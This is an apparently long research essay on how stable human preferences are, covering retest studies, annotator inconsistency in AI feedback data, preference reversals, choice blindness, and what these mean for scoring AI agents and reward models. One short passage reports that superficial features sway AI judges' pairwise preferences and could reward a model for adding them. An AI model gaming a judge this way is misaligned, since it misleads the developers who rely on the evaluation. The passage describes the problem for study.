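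Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, but people also switch answers when their pay depends on their choices. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; journal version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva had participants choose between lotteries with known odds and paid them for one randomly selected round. In the first part, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. In a later part, 71% switched even though they knew the same question would come up three times in a row.

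These percentages count people who ever switched, so they are a poor measure of how often a typical answer changes. Nearly all the switching happened on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. When the experimenters multiplied the stakes by ten on one such question, half the participants still did not give the same answer all three times.

Some of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants changed their answers when a question was repeated immediately, while they would still have remembered it. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore doubt two standard explanations for switching, that tastes fluctuate and that people with stable tastes make mistakes. Under either explanation, people wouldn't switch on consecutive repeats if their tastes stayed fixed and they learned nothing new in between. Agranov and Ortoleva think it more likely that people mix their answers on purpose. On some questions,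 participants could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Of those who switched on consecutive repeats, 79% said afterwards that they had meant to, usually to hedge or diversify.

The paper concedes that tastes could change even between consecutive screens, which would also fit the data. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence too, because people sometimes defend a choice they never made (choice blindness). Later experiments reached different conclusions. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the switching and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney) tested competing explanations for why people choose mixtures of options, and attributed most of the effect to stochastic choice and only a small part to a preference for mixing.

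Moral choices show a similar pattern. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made sixty choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features reshuffled. The analysis covers 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second, because the others gave too few answers.

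In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed. On three controversial pairs, the figures were 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

This measure makes people look more consistent than retest agreement does. It is the share of a person's answers that favored the patient she chose more often, so it cannot fall below 50%. If that share is s, two of her answers picked at random match with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is 0.76 for s = 0.86. Participants varied considerably in stability, and accounting for the reported spread raises the estimate of retest agreement on the controversial pairs to about 0.8.

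Participants seem to have changed their answers because the choices were close, not because they rushed or misclicked. They switched most on pairs where their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims. On one controversial pair, they took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they gave the other one. They were also asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time.

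The paper also includes a control that other retest studies could copy. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, logistic models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs. Models fitted to a simulated participant who applied one fixed rule without errors agreed on only 89.3%, because sixty answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. That imprecision accounts for more than half of the 17 points of apparent inconsistency in real participants.

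*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the larger follow-up, is better placed to separate noise from real change. It started with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. They departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to separate sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Pure noise would not produce that trend, so some participants' ways of deciding had probably changed.

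Some of them were considering fewer features by the end. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading about kidney patients. An agent should follow the later answers if they came from reflection and ignore them if they came from boredom, but it can't tell which from the choices alone.

### Rating the same AI reply twice

Developers train language models on human ratings, and most raters see each item once. Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score AI replies in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673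 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

They then took 44 cases in PRISM where one person had given different scores to identical exchanges with the same AI model, and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: there is no preference to report | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
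| Constructed preference: the person forms it while rating | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the elicitation |
| Measurement artefact: the rating task has failed | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63, 85 | 1 | Use for training |

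The classification is useful because each kind needs a different remedy. A retest would still miss some problems. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same scores twice, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

An appendix shows that the annotator saw the same reply both times in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the other 71, the annotator rated two different replies, and liking one more than the other isn't really an inconsistency. The main text reports 683 similar PRISM pairs, 19.9% of them inconsistent, but another appendix lists 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The two counts cannot describe the same set of pairs, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

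The researchers selected the 44 exact repeats because their scores were inconsistent, and left out exact repeats that received similar scores. Those 44 would be most of the cases if there were 60 exact repeats altogether, but only about 2% if there were 2,000. The researchers acknowledge that the 44 cases give no base rate, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of contradictions, not of ratings. They also used that label mainly where they could think of no plausible preference, so it is unsurprising that every greeting received it. The ratings also belong to longer conversations. One person scored the same polite reply to a thank-you message at 100 and at 50, which would make sense if only one of the conversations had gone well.

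The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differ in meaning. In one pair, for example, one prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and the other is about what personal details the school keeps. These four pairs account for 392 of the observations. By the appendix's criteria, 106 of the 392 show an annotator scoring the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, and all 106 are among the 240 "inconsistencies" even though the researchers expected that difference.

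The prompts in each of the other three pairs make the same request in different words, and these pairs are a fairer test of framing. The two scores differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of 281 observations, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Gaps above 30 points made up 5.0% of observations for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator scored 100 and 0.

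Even here, the annotators may have been responding to a real difference between the prompts. One reactor prompt asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and its average score was 79.6. The other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which sounds a little more like an engineer's problem, and its average score was 64.7. In a small extra survey, two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed their scores by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

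Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. To identify these annotators, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her scores within a theme by the variance of the same number of her scores drawn at random. Annotators with low ratios, meaning more consistent scores, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those with high ratios. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness.

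But the ratio is not a retest, because the prompts within a theme differ, and some are worse than others. Suppose two annotators each rate five harmless prompts at 5. One then gives 100 to all five prompts about self-harm, and the other gives 40, 55, 70, 85 and 95. The first has a ratio of zero. The second has a ratio of about a third and a lower average, so she appears less consistent and more permissive. Yet both might repeat their own scores exactly next week. The first annotator has reached the top of the scale and can't score the worse prompts any higher. Dividing by each person's overall variance doesn't remove this effect, because the harmless prompts keep that variance high.

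The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In simulations with five-person panels, panels of only low-ratio annotators flipped 17 verdicts and panels of only high-ratio annotators flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11.3%. Together the two counts make 28 flips, or 18.7%, which suggests that the published figure combines them.

Some people give very different scores to the same exchange, and roughly one in six reworded requests changed an annotator's score by more than 30 points. A planned retest would show how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. That many repeats is enough to spot someone answering at random, but not to measure anyone's consistency precisely. If an annotator matches herself on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for her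 retest agreement runs from about 0.58 to 0.92.

### The best score an agent could get

A person's retest agreement doesn't limit how often an agent can match her answers. An evaluator may assume that it does, reasoning that if her retest agreement is 0.80, software can't predict her better than she predicts herself. Researchers who build AI stand-ins often divide a stand-in's accuracy by the person's agreement with herself after two weeks, and treat 100% as a perfect score.

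The arithmetic says otherwise. Suppose that each question has two options, that the person has an underlying answer to each, and that on every occasion she gives the wrong one with probability e, independently of what she said before. Her two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so her retest agreement R is

R = (1 − e)² + e²

An agent that knows her underlying answers matches her whenever she gives the right one, so its expected score is 1 − e. Solving for e gives

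best score = 1 − e = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

With R = 0.80, e is about 0.113 and the best score is about 0.887. This is higher than R because a retest compares two noisy answers, while the best agent's answer has no noise. An exact copy of the person, errors included, would score only 0.80.

The figure of 0.887 assumes the same error rate on every question. If she is instead perfectly stable on half the questions and has a retest agreement of 0.60 on the rest, her overall agreement is still 0.80, but the best possible score falls to 0.862. That is the average of 1 on the stable half and (1 + √0.2)/2, or 0.724, on the other. At the extreme, she could have firm views on 60% of the questions and toss a coin on the remaining 40%, which would lower the best possible score to 0.80.

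| Where a retest agreement of 0.80 comes from | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| The same error rate, 11.3%, on every question | 0.887 |
| Half perfectly stable, half with a retest agreement of 0.60 | 0.862 |
| 60% perfectly stable, 40% coin tosses | 0.800 |

Under these assumptions, the best possible score is at least as high as the retest agreement. If she gives her more common answer with probability p, an agent that always predicts that answer scores p on average, while her two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than p. Converse's figure of 13 in 20 would imply a maximum score of 0.65 if some people have firm views and the rest answer at random, or about 0.77 if everyone has a view and errs equally often. Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Asking each question many times would be enough, because people with firm views would always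 give the same answer and people with none would split their answers evenly.

Asking a person the same question repeatedly can't always show whether her answers vary because she makes mistakes or because her preferences change. Imagine two travellers who choose repeatedly between tickets A and B. One always wants A but picks B by mistake 11.3% of the time. The other always picks the ticket she wants, but each time she chooses, she wants A with probability 0.887 and B otherwise. If each of them chooses twice on a thousand occasions, both will take A twice about 787 times, B twice about 13 times, and one of each about 200 times. An agent that always books A will match about 88.7% of either traveller's choices, even though it always books what the first traveller wants and books the wrong ticket for the second about one time in nine.

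An evaluator needs other evidence to decide between them. If the traveller corrects herself when asked to confirm on screen, she probably made a mistake. Participants in the kidney study seldom corrected themselves, and some of the lottery participants paid to have the choice made by a coin flip.

### Does human agreement cap the score?

The idea of a human ceiling is common in machine learning, though it is usually based on agreement between two annotators rather than one annotator's agreement with herself. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, trace it through research papers, university lectures and textbook slides. In 2015, word-similarity researchers collected a new test set because systems had reached the level of annotator agreement on the existing ones, which the researchers therefore treated as exhausted.

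By 2017, Boguslav and Cohen had found twenty published systems that beat this supposed ceiling. Richie and colleagues used simulations to show why this happens. They simulated two annotators who labelled items with the same tendencies and the same amount of randomness, then trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. Since the two simulated annotators were identical, the result also applies to one annotator who labels everything twice.

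Low human agreement is still a reasonable warning that scores will be low, because in the simulations, annotators who agreed more with each other also tended to agree more with the model. The model also has to be good enough to exceed human agreement. When Richie and colleagues hid information that the annotators were using, the model fell below human agreement if that information mattered enough. For years most real systems scored below human agreement, which may be why people came to treat it as a ceiling.

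Treating retest agreement as a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy can hide how much the model could still improve. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a model that predicts which of two AI replies a user will prefer. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same reply in 68.0% of them. Where they had first called one reply "much better", they favoured it again in 34 of 46 comparisons, or 73.9%. The model was right on 72.8% of the "much better" pairs, so if retest agreement were the limit, it could gain only about one more point. The formula puts the best possible score at 84.6% instead. That estimate is rough, because participants could also call the replies about equal and because 46 comparisons is a small sample. The true retest agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%, which would put the best possible score between 72% and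 91% and leave the model with anywhere from nothing to about eighteen points to gain.

An agent can even beat 1 − e if the person's errors are predictable. If a traveller picks the wrong ticket mainly on pages that put the price first, an agent could raise its score by learning to predict those mistakes from the page.

### Spearman's correction

For ratings and other numerical answers, the usual tool is older than any of these studies. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random error in two measurements pulls the correlation between them towards zero, and gave a formula to undo the effect:

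corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that isn't error, and researchers often estimate it by the correlation between test and retest. Suppose an agent's predictions correlate at 0.60 with a person's ratings, and her ratings correlate at 0.64 with her ratings a week later. If the agent always gives the same prediction for the same item, its reliability is 1, and the correlation corrected for error in her ratings is 0.60/√0.64 = 0.75. Dividing by 0.64 instead of its square root would give 0.94, which would make a mediocre agent look nearly perfect.

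The square root has the same role here as in the two-option formula. If a person's underlying answers split evenly between two options, a retest agreement of 0.80 corresponds to a retest correlation of 0.60. A perfect predictor would then correlate with her answers at √0.60, or about 0.775, which means matching 88.7% of them.

The correction assumes that her errors average zero and are unrelated to her true ratings, to her errors on other occasions, and to the agent's errors. It also assumes that her true ratings don't change between test and retest. If she remembers her first answers, the retest correlation is too high and the correction too small. If she changes her mind, the correction is too large, and in a small sample it can produce a correlation above 1.

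A third round of answers helps separate real change from noise. Under a standard model with equally reliable rounds, reliability is the correlation between rounds one and two, times that between rounds two and three, divided by that between rounds one and three. If all three correlations are 0.40, reliability is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.40 = 0.40. Dividing the correlation between the first and last rounds by this reliability gives the correlation between people's underlying views in those rounds. Here it is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1, so nobody's relative position has changed. Achen's reply to Converse relied on this kind of reasoning. It can show that the answers were noisy and the underlying positions stable, but the noise could still come from vague questions or from people who had no view.

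Repeating a question won't reveal an error that the person makes every time. The traveller who kept pricing an hour's layover at about $5 would pass any retest that used the same words.

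## Changing the question while keeping the options

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked a student three times to choose between two bets, and he chose the same one each time. They also asked him three times for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, and each time he put the higher price on the bet he had turned down. Repeating only one of the two questions would not have revealed that his answers conflicted.

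This is a *preference reversal*, and an evaluator can find one only by asking about the same options in a different way.

### An almost certain $4 or a chance of $16

One of the original pairs was:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

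Participants first chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw each bet on its own, imagined owning a ticket to play it, and named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. Someone who values the safe bet more should both choose it and ask more for it. But many people chose the safe bet and then asked more for the long shot.

In the first experiment, 173 male students answered questions about six such pairs, with no real money involved. Every time they chose the safe bet, 127 students (73%) reversed. Only 17% ever reversed in the other direction, by choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher. The students also reported clear preferences when they chose. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with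 it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think choosing and pricing lead people to process the same information differently. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the $16 and adjusts downwards for the poor odds, but not far enough. The safe bet's $4 needs almost no adjustment. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the odds and the losses directly. Consistent with this explanation, students asked $3.56 more than the average payoff for the long shots and seven cents less than the average payoff for the safe bets.

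A second experiment used 49 pairs and asked for buying prices. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize was unrelated to how many people chose the long shot. The possible losses affected choices but not prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could explain the reversals. In their model, each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safe bet, the first experiment's results require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, which is impossible because its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5. Even at p = 0.5, where the model comes closest, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

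Economists had reason to doubt a result from students who were imagining their bets. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit it as it applied to economics. They suspected, among other things, that people answered carelessly because nothing was at stake, so they paid one group according to its decisions and another a flat fee. Choices of the safe bet led to a reversal about 56% of the time with the flat fee and about 70% with real incentives. The incentives didn't remove the effect, though the increase may not mean much, since the reversal rate also depends on how many people choose the safe bet.

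### A perfect agent that scores 54%

Suppose an agent predicts all of these choices correctly, and an evaluator scores it against the prices, counting an answer as right if it names the bet the person priced higher. A cruder agent always names the long shot. The proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report for their three experiments determine both agents' scores.

| | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real bets |
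|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Share of safe-bet choices that reversed | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Perfect predictor of choices, scored against prices | 54% | 60% | 63% |
| "Always the long shot", scored against prices | 88% | 61% | 70% |
| "Always the long shot", scored against choices | 49% | 47% | 43% |

The agent that predicts everyone's choices perfectly does little better than a coin toss in the first column, and scores lower than the crude agent in all three columns. If the evaluator scores the same answers against choices instead, the first agent gets 100% and the crude one falls below 50%.

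Random error explains little of this. In the third experiment, participants played the bets for money on a roulette wheel, gave every answer three times, and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they chose the safe bet.

An evaluator could reasonably pick the method that resembles the agent's job. Past choices are the closer match for an agent that picks a ticket from a list, while an agent that bids for an upgrade in an auction needs a price. The traveller's $5 for an hour of layover was a price, so it might predict her choice between two itineraries badly even if she had correctly imagined the wait at the airport.

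### Rating AI answers and ranking them

Developers who collect feedback on AI answers must similarly choose between asking people to rate each answer alone and asking them which of two answers is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tried both methods on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs. After the researchers converted the ratings into rankings (a 5 beats a 4), the two methods gave different results for 59.4% of pairs.

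Most of this disagreement comes from ties, which makes it look worse than the gambling result. In 45.0% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Among the pairs where both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Different people did the rating and the ranking, so some of the disagreement must be between people. In the paper, one worker's comparison agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point for pairs where only one side called a tie. The same scoring rule gives 63.1% for ratings against rankings (40.6% full matches, plus half of 45.0%). So changing the method produced about as much disagreement as changing the worker. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the 63.1% compares two panels of three, which should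 be less noisy than a single worker. The method may therefore have had some effect of its own, but its size can't be measured with this design.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the choice between ratings and rankings changes which model wins. They trained one scoring model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each scoring model picked the best of 64 candidate answers from Alpaca, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people ranked the answers, the version trained on rankings gained 11.2 percentage points over plain Alpaca, and the version trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people rated the answers, the version trained on ratings did better, gaining 5.0 points to the other's 4.3.

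The reversal itself is weak evidence. A lead of 0.7 points is about four of the 553 test questions, and another batch of crowdworkers could easily have reversed it. The loss of a six-point lead is harder to dismiss, and it would matter to a developer choosing between the two versions.

Later work finds the mismatch in AI judges too. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a judge may give one answer a lower score than another and still prefer it when it sees both. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ties were much more common than contradictions. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of cases, the same score in 42.5%, and a lower score in 7.4%. A finer scale can break many of the ties, and *TrustJudge* creates one by using the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible scores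 instead of a single whole number. But breaking ties doesn't settle which method to trust when scores and direct comparisons favor different answers.

The evidence on that question conflicts. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave answers features that appeal to AI judges without making the answers better. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. A developer who ranks models by pairwise comparison could therefore reward a model for learning to add such features.

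Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, found that comparing documents identified their intended quality far better than scoring them did. Practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, sometimes by scoring it against a detailed list of criteria and sometimes by choosing between two documents. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at one of three quality levels. The lawyers' choices correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average, and their scores at 0.150. The choices also took less than half the time.

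The gap was smaller for single judgements, where choices put the intended better document first 66.9% of the time and scores did so 54.2% of the time. The result also assumes that the intended order is right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of quality is independent of method, so they used the prompts to create the differences between documents. Lawyers choosing between whole documents may have responded to whatever the prompts changed most visibly. A checklist of legal points also differs from a single overall rating, so the study doesn't show that choices would beat the kind of ratings Bansal and colleagues collected.

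An evaluator also can't choose a judge just because it contradicts itself least. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges compare texts that people had already graded. The judges were inconsistent mostly on pairs of similar quality, and their inconsistency was a poor predictor of how well they recovered the human ranking. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) far more often than GPT-5.4-nano, but its final ranking wasn't significantly worse.

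A better test would have the same people use both methods, and use each of them twice. Retest agreement would then show how much mismatch to expect from noise. Leaving ties aside, suppose that a person's choices have a retest agreement of R₁ and her rankings by rating have a retest agreement of R₂. If both reflect one underlying ranking, and slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, the two methods should agree with each other on this share of pairs:

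expected agreement = (1 + √((2R₁ − 1)(2R₂ − 1))) / 2

With retest agreements of 0.80 and 0.70, the two methods should agree with each other on about 0.745 of pairs. If they agreed on only 0.55 of a large set of pairs, noise of this kind couldn't explain the gap. Nor could it explain the results of the student who gave every answer three times. His choices and his prices should have agreed almost perfectly, but they never did.

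The correction matters most when people see little difference between two replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one reply "slightly better" favoured it again three days later in only 58.6% of comparisons. For pairs like those, ratings and rankings would often disagree even if the choice between the two methods had no effect on people's answers.

### Defending an answer they didn't choose

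People may also fail to notice when someone replaces their answer. In the original *choice blindness* experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked which they preferred, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

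In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted this to AI feedback. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, the next page showed the answer they had picked and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, it showed the other answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none.

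One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the answer the participant had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

This behaviour would be odd if people had firm views about these answers, but some participants evidently kept something from their first judgement. In 34.5% of the swaps, the written reason matched the answer the participant had originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. The reason matched the substituted text in only 21% of swaps, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it").

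Failing to notice a swap is partly a failure of memory. The participants had just read two unfamiliar passages, often similar ones, and could no longer see them side by side. A diner who prefers one of two red wines may not notice if the waiter pours the other, but that wouldn't mean she had no preference when she tasted them. Some participants may also have noticed and said nothing, since they were being paid and the website seemed authoritative. Wu found that 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, counting responses to the final questionnaire.

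The pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The sample of 50 people was small. Wu puts the share of undetected swaps between 86.2% and 94.2%, but each person contributed four swaps and all 18 detections came from 11 people, so the range should probably be wider.

The 91% isn't an error rate for preference data either, because the swap came after the participant had clicked, and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored the original click. An experimenter would have to ask for the choice again after the swap to show that the preference itself was fragile. Wu cites earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes in which the swapped answer carried over into later choices or voting intentions. This study didn't ask again, and Wu lists repeat testing as future work.

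#### What happens when the labels are wrong

In another experiment, Wu tested how much wrong labels affect *reward models*, which learn from human comparisons to score AI answers. Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 labelled pairs, swapped the labels on a random fraction of them, and trained reward models on the result. Wu then measured how often each model agreed with the labels on a separate, uncorrupted test set.

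| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, smaller model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

When 50% of the labels are swapped, they contain no information and the model is guessing. Swapping 30% of the labels removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing, and swapping 10% removed about a twentieth. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. With the smaller model, it halved when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels, and with a larger one, it halved at 33%.

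The difference arises because random label swaps can weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose people favour answer A over B in 80% of labels. If 30% of all labels are swapped at random, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. A still wins, so a model that learns these shares still picks the right answer and loses no accuracy. But A's strength relative to B, the ratio of their shares, drops from 4 to about 1.6. Accuracy depends only on which answer wins, so an evaluator who measures only accuracy will miss most of the damage.

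On this reading, the experiment is reassuring about random errors, which mostly don't change the winner. Errors concentrated in particular places are worse. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels for which the answers differed least according to the model, the useful signal almost disappeared, while swapping the clearest 30% did much less harm. If the method of asking mainly affects close calls, as the findings on close pairs suggest, its errors will be more like those in the first swap than like random ones.

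### Practice and discovered preferences

Charles Plott, whose 1979 experiments had failed to remove preference reversals, later gave probably the best argument that people still have stable preferences. His *discovered preference hypothesis*, from 1996, is that people need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they want. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and often wrong, but with experience they settle on answers that reflect consistent preferences. On this view, a preference reversal is a beginner's mistake, and an unsurprising one, since very few people have ever had to name a selling price for a gamble.

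Markets provide this kind of practice, and reversals become less common in them. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, varied incentives, repetition, feedback and the way people stated their values, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals had persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method, whereas Grether and Cox made them rarer.

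Another experiment used an auction in which sellers do best by asking for exactly what a bet is worth to them. When economists compared the opening prices with the same people's choices, they found the usual reversals. By the closing round, the reversals were significantly smaller in dollars. This is an improvement, but someone who once asked three dollars too much for the long shot and now asks ten cents too much may still rank the bets the wrong way round.

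General experience with gambling doesn't seem to be enough to make people's choices and prices agree. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated their study with casino patrons in Las Vegas, who also chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Plott can reply that roulette players practise placing bets but almost never selling them.

It is also unclear whether people in a market are discovering their own preferences. In 2003 the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden suggested that repeated markets might instead shape values, because people move their prices towards the prices they see. If everyone starts by asking too much for the long shot and then moves towards a common price, reversals could fade without anyone learning what the bet is worth to them.

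The student who gave every answer three times shows the difficulty in one person. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of his interview. He valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, but always preferred to play the safe bet. Lichtenstein, who interviewed him, explained the consequences. He would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for 401. He would then own nothing and be 149 points poorer, and the cycle could repeat. The student saw the problem at once and laughed.

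He still couldn't resolve the inconsistency. Cutting the long shot's price to 399 would have made him consistent, but he said it was worth more than that to him. He also didn't think he would be happier playing the long shot. Of the 11 people interviewed this way, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money they could lose, and two refused. The nine changes don't clearly support Plott, because the interviewers were pressing people to be consistent, and a person can become consistent by changing either answer.

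To find out whether practice corrects a mistake or creates a preference, an experimenter could give people different kinds of practice and then the same test. The experiment would start with 200 people who all choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher. Half would practise in a market where other traders, secretly working for the experimenter, ask high prices for the long shot, and half in a market where those traders ask low prices. Everyone would play the bets many times and see what they win. The experimenter would then test each person alone, with new bets of the same kind and no market prices in view.

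If practice reveals existing preferences, choices and prices should agree in both groups, and the groups should favour the safe bet about equally often, say 70% and 72% of the time. If practice creates the preferences, each group may become just as consistent, but one could favour the safe bet 40% of the time and the other 80%. If the reversals return as soon as the market is gone, people have learned little beyond how to follow a market. The usual before-and-after comparison of a single group can't show whether practice revealed the preferences or created them, because the group would stop reversing in either case.

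Even clear evidence for Plott's view would help with AI feedback less than it seems. Annotators typically judge a pair of answers once and never find out whether the one they picked served anybody well, so they get repetition without feedback. An evaluator could provide feedback, for instance by having annotators follow two AI-written recipes before choosing between them, but that is slow and expensive, and for many tasks nobody knows what the right feedback would be. Learning from feedback is more practical for purchases that people make often. Someone who orders groceries through an agent every week quickly learns which substitutions she minds, so her tenth order is a better reference than her first. The traveller may fly from Melbourne to Washington only once or twice in her life, which would give her little chance to learn her preferences this way.

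## Comparing what people say with what they choose

Someone giving a task to an AI agent can describe what she wants or let the agent look at her past choices. People contradict themselves when they choose between two bets and then price them, so their descriptions and choices probably don't always agree either. When the two conflict, an evaluator has to pick one to score the agent against.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

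Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent learns more about people's preferences from what they say or from what they choose. They recruited American adults online and had each of them choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each participant then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries on their behalf. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. They then chose from 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang used these later choices as the reference.

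For each participant, the researchers ran two agents on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One agent saw the 13 earlier choices and the other saw only the prompt. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because the lottery that decided their bonus could come from either agent's decisions or their own. Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers excluded six whose prompts were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the prompt, leaving 267.

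| What the agent knew about the participant | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices, both on easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

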